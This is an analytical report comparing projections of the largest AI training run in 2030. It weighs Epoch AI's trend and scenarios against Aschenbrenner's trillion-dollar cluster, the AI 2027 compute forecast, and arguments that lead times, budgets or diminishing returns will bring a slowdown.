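Epoch's projection from May 2025 has a low and a high case. Regulators had begun to use training compute to decide which models to cover (the EU's AI Act has a threshold of 1e25 FLOP), and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many models will pass such thresholds each year. To do this, Epoch estimated the size of the largest run from the money spent on the cluster, the computing speed a dollar buys, and the length of the run.

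In the median scenario, past trends continue. In the conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints, developers finish the clusters already under construction, and investment then levels off. In the aggressive scenario, investors become convinced that AI will soon automate much of the economy, and developers get around the usual construction delays.

| Scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | First model above 1e28 FLOP | Models above 1e26 FLOP by 2030 | Largest run in 2030, converted to FLOP |
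|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 2029 | 61 | about 4e28 |
| Median | $200 billion | 2028 | 235 | about 3e29 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 2027 | 528 | about 1e30 |

The last column is a rough conversion, since Epoch gives cluster sizes in dollars. It uses values from the middle of Epoch's ranges: $35,000 for an H100 with its share of the servers and network, a speed between the 16-bit and 8-bit figures, 40% utilization, computing per dollar that grows by a factor of 1.3 each year, and a run of about six months. If the run lasted two months, the median cluster would complete about 9e28 FLOP, nearly the figure in *AI in 2030*.

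Epoch AI's median scenario assumes slower investment growth than the historical trend, so it isn't quite the plain extrapolation that Epoch calls it. Epoch starts from a cluster costing about $3 billion at the beginning of 2025 and puts historical investment growth at about threefold a year. Five years at that rate would lead to more than $700 billion, while reaching the scenario's $200 billion takes growth of only 2.3-fold a year.

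Part of the gap exists because Epoch lowered its projections after checking how much power they would require. It had first set the median at roughly $300 billion and the aggressive case at $2 trillion. It then added up the electricity needed to train all the models in each scenario and decided that the totals for 2030 were too high. In the median case, those models together use about five times as much compute as the largest run. After the cuts, training would take about 50 GW in the median scenario, half of the roughly 100 GW that Epoch expected all AI to have worldwide. The aggressive scenario would still take about 700 GW, which Epoch considers plausible but unlikely. It would also need up to $13 trillion of hardware, almost half of US GDP.

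Epoch found that the scenarios roughly agreed with forecasts of the largest investment of 2028 by 13 of its own staff. This is weak support, because the staff had presumably read the same research. The largest cluster costs 33 times as much in the aggressive scenario as in the conservative one, and almost all of that difference comes from what investors believe about AI. Epoch's uncertainty about chip prices and run length is smaller, a factor of 3 to 10.

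### What changed between 2024 and 2025

| Assumption | 2024 report | *AI in 2030* | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting run | Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8e25 FLOP | Leading models of 2025, implicitly 1e26 | New evidence |
| Growth in compute | 4.1-fold a year | 4- to 5-fold a year | Almost none |
| Run length | 2 to 9 months, and rising | About 2 months, and steady | New evidence |
| Power for the run | Supply: 8 GW (2 to 45) | Demand: about 10 GW | New question |
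| Data | Web text, images and video set a limit; synthetic data left out | Public text may run out before 2027; synthetic data fills the gap | Both |
| Multi-site training | Raises the power limit above that of one campus | Expected, with no limit calculated | New question |
| Investment | Left open | About $200 billion, the main uncertainty | New question |
| Headline | 2e29 FLOP is feasible | 1e29 FLOP is on trend | New question |

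The 2024 figure was a ceiling, while the 2025 figure projects a trend, so the lower number is not a downgrade. The factor of two between them equals about half a year of growth. It is also within the error from the choice of starting run, as the comparison with Grok-3 shows.

The 8 GW figure is the power Epoch thought one developer could get, while the 10 GW figure is the power a run would need, so the two aren't comparable. The difference between them doesn't show that the outlook for supply improved, because *AI in 2030* contains no new estimate of supply for a single run. The new evidence on supply is in the white paper, which raised the expected US total for AI from about 30 GW to more than 50 GW.

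The change in run length matters most of Epoch's revisions, but Epoch didn't apply it to the 2024 ceiling. With two-month runs, the 8 GW that Epoch thought available in 2024 would allow only about 8e28 FLOP, slightly less than the 2025 trend requires. The white paper's higher power total, with the same 26% share, gives 13 GW, which would allow about 1.3e29 FLOP over two months. The two revisions roughly cancel out, and the trend still fits narrowly under the ceiling.

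The success of reasoning models since Epoch's 2024 report justified relying on synthetic data, which Epoch had previously left out. Epoch also changed its question about data from how much compute the existing data could support to whether a shortage of text would end the growth in compute. The new question is easier to answer with no.

### No new figure for 2030 since

None of the work that Epoch AI lists from 2026 restates or replaces either number, so its most recent figure for 2030 is still the 1e29 FLOP of September 2025. The scaling research it listed in late November 2026 includes new measurements of chip sales, of spending by OpenAI and Anthropic, and of the largest data centers. A June analysis of the largest single sites goes only to 2028, and a May newsletter on how much of the world's compute the leading developers use goes only to 2027. Epoch's newest publications, which run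 to 18 November, don't project the largest training run either.

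## The case for larger or earlier runs

Epoch AI's 2024 limits rest mostly on what utilities and chip suppliers planned to build. Some analysts think those plans underestimate what could be built, because suppliers plan around the orders they expect, and an AI developer in a hurry can place bigger ones. Electricity costs a small fraction as much as the chips it powers, so a developer short of power can outbid almost any other customer. Epoch AI acknowledged that a buyer willing to pay for new power stations could have them in three to five years. Stations ordered in 2025 or 2026 could therefore be running before the end of the decade, and utility forecasts from 2024 would not have included them.

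Forecasts of demand have risen, as this argument predicts. In 2023 Schneider Electric, which sells power equipment, expected AI data centers worldwide to need 14 to 19 GW in 2028. In early 2024 SemiAnalysis forecast about 80 GW for the same year, not counting cooling, and in 2025 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, extrapolated from chip production and got 117 GW. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) collects these figures. They show that forecasters can be wrong by a factor of six within two years. But these are forecasts of demand, and the power still has to be supplied.

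### Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on how soon AI might overtake human experts. In the chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* he started from GPT-4's cluster and projected to 2030, using his estimate that training compute grows about 3.2-fold a year. The last column of the table converts his clusters to Epoch's terms, assuming 8-bit arithmetic, 40% utilization and a 100-day run.

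| Year | H100-equivalents in the largest cluster | Cost | Power | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | 2e25 (GPT-4 itself) |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW | 7e26 |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | 7e27 |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | 7e28 |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | 7e29 |

Aschenbrenner estimates that his projected 2030 cluster would provide 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, or 2e29 FLOP, the same as Epoch's figure. The two 2024 forecasts disagree mainly about the size of the cluster. Epoch's run needs 16 to 20 million H100-equivalents and 6 GW for about six months. Aschenbrenner's cluster is at least five times as large and draws 100 GW, 11 times what *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects for the leading machine of 2030.

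Much of the gap in power comes from different assumptions about chip efficiency. Aschenbrenner assumed 1 kW per H100-equivalent in every year because he thought chip designers had already made most of the easy gains from specialization and lower precision. Epoch expects 425 W by 2030, which would reduce his cluster's power demand to a little over 40 GW. If Epoch is right about chip efficiency and companies build a cluster as large as Aschenbrenner expects, the largest run could reach 7e29 FLOP in 100 days, or 1.3e30 in six months.

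He also counted the full cost of building a cluster, because a company can't rent the world's largest one for three months. He guessed that total AI investment would roughly double each year, from about $150 billion in 2024 to $8 trillion in 2030. AI would then use as much electricity as the whole US generated in 2024, and four times TSMC's 2024 capacity for advanced chips. As a precedent, he cited investment in British railways, which totaled about 40% of one year's GDP over the 1840s, or an average of 4% a year. That makes his $1 trillion for 2027 (3% of US GDP) look possible, but it gives little support to his 2030 figure, which would be more than a quarter of US GDP.

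Aschenbrenner called these numbers rough estimates. He thought a $100 billion cluster would probably be enough to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the mental work people do, so he was projecting the trend rather than estimating what AI progress required. He has since started a fund that invests in AI, which gives him a financial stake in the argument.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

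Dean starts from chip production instead of past training runs. He projects that the world's stock of AI chips will grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, or 2.25-fold a year. He expects chips to get 1.35 times better each year and manufacturers to make 1.65 times as many. He based the production rate on advanced packaging and memory. TSMC had announced that it would expand advanced packaging 1.6-fold a year, but it had just managed about 2.5-fold, so Dean assumed it would double. He assumed the same for memory, then cut both rates because newer chips are harder to make.

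The leading company's share of that stock rises from about 5% in 2024 to between 15% and 20%, so its computing power grows 3.4-fold a year. Dean uses invented names for the models trained with that computing power.

| Run | Dates | World stock (H100-equivalents) | Leader's share | Part used for the run | Compute, 16-bit FLOP | In Epoch's 8-bit terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | Oct 2024 to May 2025 | 10 million | 6% | 40% | 1e27 | 2e27 |
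| Agent-1 | Jul 2025 to Feb 2026 | 18 million | 9% | 40% | 4e27 | 8e27 |
| Agent-2 | Apr 2026 to Mar 2027 | 38 million | 14% | 36% | 2e28 | 4e28 |
| Agent-3 | Mar to Aug 2027 | 60 million | 16% | 24% | adds 1e28 | adds 2e28 |
| Agent-4 | Aug to Dec 2027 | 80 million | 18% | 20% | adds 1e28 | adds 2e28 |

Multiplying the three middle columns for Agent-2 gives 1.9 million H100-equivalents, which complete about 2e28 FLOP in eleven months. The last two runs continue training the same model. If those two are counted as one run, the total by December 2027 is 8e28 FLOP in Epoch's terms, or 40% of 2e29 three years before the end of 2030.

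Dean's forecast ends there, but he expects a shortage of wafers to slow growth in chip production to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027. Extending his figures at that rate, and ignoring chips that wear out, gives a world stock of about 370 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2029. If the leader still had 20% of that stock and still used a fifth of its share for training runs, it could complete about 2e29 FLOP in six months of 2030. Using 80% of its share would give about 8e29 FLOP. So even a forecast known for predicting fast progress implies a 2030 run on Epoch's trend, unless the developer concentrates its chips far more than Dean expects.

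Spending, revenue and power use grow almost as fast. The leader's computing bill goes from $6 billion in 2024 to $100 billion in 2027, and its revenue from $4 billion to $140 billion. Dean cites the forecasting group FutureSearch, which found that no company had ever gone from $1 billion to $100 billion in revenue as quickly as this would require. By December 2027 the leader draws about 10 GW. AI as a whole draws 62 GW, about 50 GW of it in the US. Epoch's 2024 central estimate for AI in the US was 30 GW in 2030.

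OpenAI's plans have since come close to these numbers. Its internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027 matches Dean's projection for the leading company, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, as Epoch AI reports. Dean projected $40 billion for that year.

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project checked its *AI 2027* predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Across all the measures it graded, progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Compute was mostly on schedule, and OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion. One of the graders later wrote in a comment on the Second Thoughts site that revenue had moved further ahead of the prediction.

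The largest training run was probably smaller than Dean forecast. The group's best guess, with what it called extremely wide uncertainty, was that no leading company had trained anything substantially larger than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5 used roughly 2e26 FLOP, a fifth of what Dean forecast for Agent-0 by May 2025. Chips arrived about as fast as he forecast, but developers apparently used them for other things. The group also expected growth in training compute to slow, and moved its forecast for when AI overtakes human researchers from 2027 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

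### What developers say one run will need

In July 2025 Anthropic wrote that it anticipated using a 2 GW data center for a single training run in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. It assumed that a handful of US competitors would want the same, for a total of 20 to 25 GW for frontier training, and that inference would need at least as much. It concluded from this and the outside forecasts that the US should have at least 50 GW for AI by 2028.

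If Epoch's efficiency trend continues, an H100-equivalent would need about 630 W in 2028. A 5 GW site could then complete about 5e28 FLOP in 100 days, or 1e29 in six months. A run of that size would come two years earlier than *AI in 2030* projects. The site's 5 GW is 2.5 to 5 times the power that Epoch and EPRI projected for the largest run of 2028.

Anthropic's figures assume that the US "unlocks its energy sector's potential". In the same document, Anthropic argues that the country was not on track to do so, and asks the government for faster permits, access to federal land and quicker grid connections. Anthropic benefits from a large, early figure when making these requests. It cites outside support for 5 GW, but that support is for 2028 to 2030. IFP, a US think tank whose work Anthropic cites, gives 2030 as the date for clusters of that size, based on companies' plans and provided there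 is enough power. In February 2026 Anthropic repeated the 50 GW figure while promising to cover any rise in consumers' electricity prices that its data centers cause. According to TechBriefly's *Anthropic commits to 100% funding for AI-driven grid upgrades* (2026), it now said the US would need that much "over the next several years".

OpenAI has talked about sites more than training runs. It plans a 3.2 GW data center in southeastern Georgia that should come online in 2028, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*. If OpenAI used the whole site for one run, it could complete about 6e28 FLOP in six months. Announcing the site doesn't commit OpenAI to such a run, since it could build in phases, build late, or use the chips to serve customers. Anthropic's 5 GW figure is a conditional forecast about a run, while OpenAI's 3.2 GW is only the planned capacity of a site.

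Some of the money behind such plans comes from chip suppliers. The same article says that AMD will invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which is buying up to 2 GW of AMD's chips, and that Nvidia is reportedly working out a guarantee of hundreds of billions of dollars in credit for an OpenAI site in Ohio. These arrangements make the sites more likely to go ahead, but they also mean that buyer and seller both benefit when people believe the larger projections.

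### What would have to speed up

Faster growth could come first from existing factories. Aschenbrenner estimated that AI chips made up less than 10% of TSMC's most advanced output in 2024, so TSMC could make many more of them by making fewer phone chips. Epoch's upper bound for 2030, with all of that capacity devoted to AI, was 1e30 to 2e31 FLOP. This assumes that TSMC can keep shifting production to AI chips and that memory and packaging keep up.

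By 2026, much of the shift in chipmaking capacity from phones and PCs to AI had happened. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview, Dylan Patel said that Nvidia had become the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix, and that no more capacity could be taken from phones and PCs. Patel founded SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the industry. Making more chips now requires new factories, which take two to three years to build, while a data center can take less than one. New factories also need more extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines from ASML, which can't raise its output quickly.

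Patel calculates that limit from the supply of EUV machines. Making a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 2 million passes through an EUV machine, including those for memory. Each machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so 3.5 machines can supply one gigawatt a year. The industry had 250 to 300 machines, and ASML was making about 70 a year, rising to around 100 by 2030. That would bring the total to about 700, enough for 200 GW of new AI chips a year if they made nothing else.

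Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he wants to add a gigawatt a week in 2030, and Patel considers that feasible because it would take only about a quarter of the 200 GW ceiling. At 425 W each, a year of such additions would be about 120 million H100-equivalents, which could complete 1.6e30 FLOP in six months. But Patel doubts that suppliers can speed up much before then. He said that they have lived through booms and busts and that few of them believe the demand forecasts. In 2024, Aschenbrenner likewise called TSMC's reluctance to try speeding up perhaps the biggest roadblock for chips. The disagreement is partly about when factory owners will change their minds, and each year they wait moves the extra chips closer to 2030 or past it.

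Aschenbrenner looked to natural gas burned near the data center for power. He calculated that about 1,200 new wells could fuel a 100 GW cluster, that 40 rigs could drill them in under a year, and that the power plants would cost about $100 billion in total and take about two years each to build. His figures for gas output imply at least 1,400 wells, but the difference barely affects his argument. He thought the real barriers were climate commitments and permits.

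He also said turbines would be the harder part, and they have been. Dubach reports in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, his May 2026 look back, that lead times for the largest gas turbines had reached six years and that manufacturers were sold out through 2027. Developers who ordered early are better placed. According to Patel, a large part of Google's 2026 spending went to deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029. Gas can therefore still help a run in 2030, but it is late for the 2027 and 2028 dates in the fastest projections.

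Larger runs also need funding. In the optimistic account, each generation of models earns enough to fund a cluster several times larger, and investors lend against the expected revenue of the next generation. Aschenbrenner expected a large technology company to reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue by about mid-2026. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly near $45 billion by May. His forecast was too optimistic, but by less than most people would have guessed in 2024.

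Epoch AI accepts that this revenue will let OpenAI and Anthropic take over a larger share of the world's chips. If the two held 20% of them and grew a third faster than the industry, they would hold about 80% within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as total production, so keeping up fourfold growth would require the whole industry to more than double its spending each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Three doublings would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, the figure in Aschenbrenner's table. Epoch says this would be possible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically, and Aschenbrenner expects roughly that. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues separately that longer construction times would push the trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

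A government could pay instead and order suppliers to put the project first. Berg and Ho (2025) estimated in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that a US national project could complete a 2e29 FLOP run by the end of 2027. They assumed that the government would pool the country's AI chips in one project and spend at most about $244 billion a year for three years, the same share of GDP as the Apollo program at its peak. That would buy about 27 million H100-equivalents, enough for 1.9e29 FLOP in 100 days. (They say 3e29 at one point, but their inputs give the lower figure.) Pooling the chips without extra spending would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five and bring the trend forward by about a year.

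Berg and Ho's power estimate looks too low. They calculate that the chips would need 7.4 GW, which the 8.8 GW of gas plants already planned for 2027 could cover with help from the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government put its own orders ahead of others. But 7.4 GW is only about 275 W per H100-equivalent. At the 550 W that Dean assumes for 2027, the project would need 15 GW in one place. Berg and Ho list 40% utilization among the inputs to their power figure, which may explain the difference, but a chip that achieves 40% of its peak speed can still draw most of its peak power.

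The larger assumption is political, because the run depends on a project that Berg and Ho don't predict will happen. They note that the conditions for one might include a war, for example over Taiwan, in which Nvidia would be less likely to be able to supply the chips. A run 500 times larger than any before it would also normally follow smaller test runs, and the schedule leaves little time for those. The three years of spending were to start in 2025, so each year without a project delays the run further.

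AI might also speed up AI development, though in Dean's forecast this increases the size of training runs surprisingly little. AI-designed chips raise the average chip's performance in 2027 from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of an H100 of the same area, a gain of 9%. The automated researchers mostly improve algorithms, and their experiments use 35% of the leading developer's compute by the end of 2027, more than its training runs use. The best model shrinks from about 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion even as it gets better.

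To make runs larger, AI would have to shorten the time it takes to build chip factories, lithography machines or gas turbines, and Dean doesn't assume that it will. The AI Futures Project leaves hardware automation out of its newer model, though it says that including automation would make its projected dates earlier. Its 2026 review also found that AI was speeding up software research less than the scenario had predicted, even though software research is easier to speed up than hardware production.

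## The case for a slowdown before 2030

Chip factories, power stations and data centers take years to build, and bigger ones usually take longer. Some analysts expect these construction times alone to slow the growth of AI computing before 2030. Others expect a slowdown because training runs can't keep getting longer, because budgets will stop growing, or because extra compute will bring smaller improvements. A developer might also choose to pause training, but none of these forecasts includes that possibility.

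### Waiting for returns

In September 2025 Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho published *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* with Epoch AI. They measure lead time from planning a new AI model to deploying it. They argue that because no one knows what a much larger model would earn, investors will spend in steps of perhaps tenfold and check the returns before committing to the next step. Larger projects take longer to build, so those returns take longer to arrive. As an example of investors' caution, Edelman and Ho cite Sam Altman's attempt in early 2024 to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure, which investors and chipmakers met with disbelief.

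Their estimates of lead time depend on what a developer has to buy or build at each level of spending.

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent AI chips | under $30 million | about zero |
| Buy AI chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
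| Upgrade a chip factory significantly | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

The evidence on lead times is best for smaller amounts of compute. Cloud companies rent out hundreds of chips, sometimes a thousand or more, at a few days' notice, which is enough for a run of about 1e24 FLOP. Meta needed six months to add 10,000 chips to a research cluster. For very large data centers the evidence is mixed. The developer Crusoe aimed to have 1.2 GW running in Abilene two years after construction began, while Meta expects its Hyperion site, at more than 1.5 GW, to take four to five years. Edelman and Ho chose the lower end of this range because companies may be able to work on several of a site's many buildings at once. For a new factory, they assumed about three years of construction and added time for permits and preparation.

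Edelman and Ho conclude that lead time grows by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in compute. A straight line fitted through the midpoints of the table gives the same result, but without the row for the new factory the increase falls to about nine months per tenfold. They also mention a milder case in which lead times grow by four months per tenfold "instead of 8 months", which doesn't match the year they use elsewhere.

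### How long the delay would be

Edelman and Ho start their forecast from OpenAI, which they thought probably had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025. They put its growth at 2.2-fold a year, based on spending of about $6 billion in mid-2024 and $13 billion a year later. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute in a little over five years. They date this to around 2030 and estimate that longer lead times would delay it to around 2035.

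The five-year delay is hard to derive from a lead time that grows by one year per tenfold increase. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold increases, so lead time would grow by 1.8 years. Edelman and Ho write that the delays accumulate, but they don't show the formula. One way to get about five years is to assume that each year's 2.2-fold increase takes longer by the total lead time added so far. The extra wait then rises from zero to 1.8 years over 5.3 steps, averaging 0.9 years per step, for a total of 4.9 years.

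The total depends on how often investors stop to wait. The table shows the delay in reaching a trillion dollars under three assumptions.

| Lead time added per tenfold | Projects overlap, so the delay counts once | Investors wait once per tenfold | Investors wait at every yearly step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.8 years | 2.8 years | 4.9 years |
| 8 months | 1.2 years | 1.9 years | 3.2 years |
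| 4 months | 0.6 years | 0.9 years | 1.6 years |

A delay until 2035 therefore requires both the longest lead times and investors who wait for each year's expansion to pay off before funding the next. That is stricter than the tenfold stages Edelman and Ho describe, and companies don't seem to behave that way. According to Patel, Google was already paying deposits in 2026 on turbines for 2028 and 2029. The argument better supports a delay of one to three years.

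With the five-year delay, OpenAI's compute at the end of 2030 would be worth about $210 billion, compared with more than $900 billion on trend. At the chip prices used earlier to convert Epoch's 2025 scenarios, that would buy roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Using all of them for six months would give about 2.5e29 FLOP, and using a fifth would give 5e28. So even these longer lead times would not rule out a 2e29 FLOP run in 2030, but a developer would have to use nearly all its chips for it.

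Edelman and Ho stress that their argument applies more directly to a developer's whole compute stock than to the size of its training runs. They thought developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one to two years, until late 2026 or late 2027, by giving training a larger share of their stock. The shift can't last much longer than that. If spending grows 2.2-fold a year and a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing each year, the stock grows about threefold a year in FLOP/s, so a run that grows fivefold needs a share about 1.7 times larger every year.

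### Ways around long lead times

Edelman and Ho raise several objections to their own argument. xAI built its Colossus cluster, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, although a project of that size usually takes one to two years. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money and can build a large site in phases. Governments could shorten the wait with enough money and political will. Investors might not need to wait for a deployed product if benchmarks became better at predicting what a model will earn.

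Colossus shows that construction time can shrink a lot for a cluster of a few hundred megawatts. It's weaker evidence for 2030, since the on-trend run would need several gigawatts and its 122-day construction time doesn't include making the chips. A site with many buildings may also be less flexible than it looks, because a company may want to see the first buildings work before it starts on the rest. Edelman and Ho doubt that shortcuts will prevent a slowdown, though they accept that it could be smaller than they estimate.

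Spending has also run ahead of their baseline. Growth of 2.2-fold a year from $13 billion would have brought OpenAI's spending to about $29 billion in 2026, but its president testified that it would be $50 billion. One fast year doesn't refute the argument, because companies placed many of the orders for 2026 earlier, when lead times were shorter, but it does raise the starting point. Repeating the calculation from $50 billion in mid-2026 gives a trillion dollars in 2030 on trend, or in late 2032 if investors wait at every yearly step. This treats a year's spending as the size of the stock, which is only roughly true.

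### The limit on run length

Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs. Its own growth rates imply about a quarter on a logarithmic scale, since run length grew 1.4-fold a year and compute grew fourfold. Growth from this source should end when runs reach about 8.6 months, because Epoch estimates that a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later.

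A simple model shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a run has to finish on a fixed date. A longer run has more time to compute, but has to start earlier, with worse algorithms and chips. Its useful output is proportional to

T x e^(-gT)

where T is the length of the run in years and g is the combined rate at which algorithms and chips improve. Output is highest when T = 1/g. With the rates Epoch used, threefold a year for algorithms and 1.35-fold for computing per dollar, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

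The limit is soft because output changes slowly around the best run length. In this model, runs of six months and a year both achieve 94% of the maximum, and an eighteen-month run achieves 70%. A developer could train past nine months without losing much, but it would use more FLOP to get a slightly worse model.

On Epoch's trend, frontier training runs lengthen 1.4-fold a year and reach the economic limit on their duration in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. That trend implies runs of about 4.4 months in mid-2025. If leading runs have settled at around two months, as the reports cited in *AI in 2030* suggest, developers stopped lengthening them well before that limit.

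When training runs stop getting longer, training compute grows about threefold a year instead of 4.2-fold, unless developers add chips faster. If that happens in May 2027, the largest run at the end of 2030 will be about 3.4 times smaller than the trend implies, or about 3e28 FLOP instead of 1e29. Epoch notes that developers could respond by building clusters faster or spreading runs over more of them, and thinks that with some engineering effort they could add newly bought chips to a run already under way.

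These responses need more power. Epoch's projection of 1e29 FLOP already assumes two-month runs, so the limit on run length doesn't lower it, but runs that short need 10 GW to reach that total. A developer with only 3 GW would need more than six months, which is still within the limit. The limit matters more for the 2024 ceiling, because its largest runs last nine months or more.

### OpenAI's own spending plan

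One developer's plans also show a slowdown. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates what OpenAI spent on research compute from 2018 to 2025, using its nonprofit tax filings and data from Epoch AI. The total includes training and experiments but not inference. Converting the dollars to FLOP took some guesswork about which chips OpenAI used and what it paid for them. The resulting estimates show research compute growing at a roughly constant exponential rate.

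For the years to 2030, they used OpenAI's projection of its computing costs, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that FLOP per dollar would keep growing at its past rate, and that growth after 2030 would stay at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, OpenAI's research compute grows at about the historical pace until around 2028 and more slowly afterward. If compute growth slows this way, they estimate that AI able to complete a month-long software task half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

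Whitfill and colleagues don't forecast the size of individual runs, and they call their scenario mainly illustrative. As a rough guide to the effect, if the largest run grew fourfold a year through 2028 but only twofold a year in 2029 and 2030, it would end the decade at a quarter of its trend size, or about 2.5e28 FLOP if the trend leads to 1e29.

Unlike the lead-time argument, this forecast doesn't depend on a theory of how investors behave. But it covers only OpenAI's spending, as the company expected it to be in September 2025. A company that planned around its expected revenue could spend more if revenue grew faster. The slower years are also the latest in the forecast, so they are the easiest to revise.

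### When budgets stop growing

Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, estimated in *Slowdown After 2028* that the speed of the largest training systems was growing about 3.55-fold a year between 2022 and 2026. Most of that growth came from budgets, which grew about 2.35-fold a year, and the rest came from cheaper computing. If budgets stopped growing, the systems would speed up only about 1.4-fold a year.

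To estimate when that might happen, he projected the cost of a training system, which was $4–5 billion in 2024 and would be $22–28 billion in 2026. At the same growth rate, it would reach $140 billion in 2028, which he called borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought couldn't happen unless AI had become far more capable by then. On those assumptions, growth would slow after 2028, and another 2,000-fold increase like the one from 2022 to 2028 would take until about 2050.

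Nesov estimated that the $140 billion system could train a model with about 5e28 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 1e29 in Epoch's 8-bit terms. Two more years of 1.4-fold annual growth would bring that to 2e29 by 2030. The slowdown Nesov projects therefore mostly affects the 2030s, provided somebody pays for the system in 2028.

Readers of the post questioned the 1.4-fold rate. One split the growth into faster chips, higher chip production and a larger share of chips in each run, and expected about 1.56-fold a year after the one-time gains ran out. Another thought that chip prices would fall as Nvidia's profit margins shrank, and that chip factories would run short of capacity around 2028. Nesov replied that removing Nvidia's margins could cut the cost of a training system by about 60% at most, a one-time gain of roughly 2.6 times as much computing for the same money. Before 2030 such a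 gain would matter more than the difference between 1.4 and 1.56, which adds only about 25% over two years.

In 2026 Nesov published a more detailed forecast, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*. He estimated how much power a leading AI company would have for its own computing, assumed that about a quarter to a third of it would go to pretraining the next model, and converted that share to FLOP for a three-month run at 40% utilization in 8-bit arithmetic.

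| Year of the model | Company's compute at the end of the year before | Power used for pretraining | Pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 to 2 GW | 0.3 GW | 1.3e27 FLOP |
| 2027 | 3 to 4 GW | 1 GW | 6e27 FLOP |
| 2028 | 10 GW | 3 GW | 2e28 FLOP |
| 2029 | 17 GW | 5 GW | 8e28 FLOP |
| 2030 | 28 GW | 7 GW | 1e29 FLOP |
| 2031 | 40 GW | 11 GW | 2.2e29 FLOP |

Nesov expects a company's power to triple each year until the end of 2027, faster than the 2.2-fold growth in spending that Edelman and Ho started from. It then grows 1.7-fold in 2028 and 1.4-fold in 2030. Pretraining runs keep growing about fourfold a year for one year longer, because the 2029 model can use Nvidia's Rubin chips, which do about 2.4 times as much work per watt as the previous generation. The 2030 model is only about 1.4 times as large as the 2029 model because it uses the same kind of chip. Nesov expects companies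 to reserve the newest chips for serving customers.

Nesov's forecast for 2030 matches the 1e29 FLOP in *AI in 2030*, although he derived it from power and chips instead of the historical trend. The two aren't fully comparable, because his figure leaves out reinforcement learning, which could add a good deal, and a six-month run on the same chips would reach 2e29. His inputs for the later years are guesses that start from a SemiAnalysis estimate of the world's AI computing, and the chips for the 2031 model didn't exist when he wrote.

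He also expects the larger runs to be less useful, because he assumes that only about 200 trillion tokens of unique training data are available. The model he projects for 2028 would ideally train on 900 trillion tokens, and the one for 2031 on 3,000 trillion. Developers could make up the difference by repeating data and training larger models than they otherwise would. He estimates that the improvement from 2028 to 2031, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, would be about two-thirds as large as the improvement from 2026 to 2028, despite taking a year longer.

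### Less improvement from each FLOP

Diminishing returns could slow growth even if power and money were available, since developers would have less reason to pay for larger runs. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, makes this argument about reinforcement learning in *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* (2025), using charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models o1 and o3. Giving a model 100 times more compute to think with raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. Getting the same gain from reinforcement learning required increasing the compute used for that training about 10,000 times.

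From GPT-1 to GPT-4, each model used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Ord estimates that matching one such step with reinforcement learning alone would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. The early increases added little to the total cost of training because reinforcement learning began as a tiny part of it. OpenAI's o3 may have used ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1 while adding only about 10% to the total cost. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, seems to have used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Ord calculates that another tenfold increase from there would make the whole run 5.5 times larger, and that a millionfold increase is out of reach.

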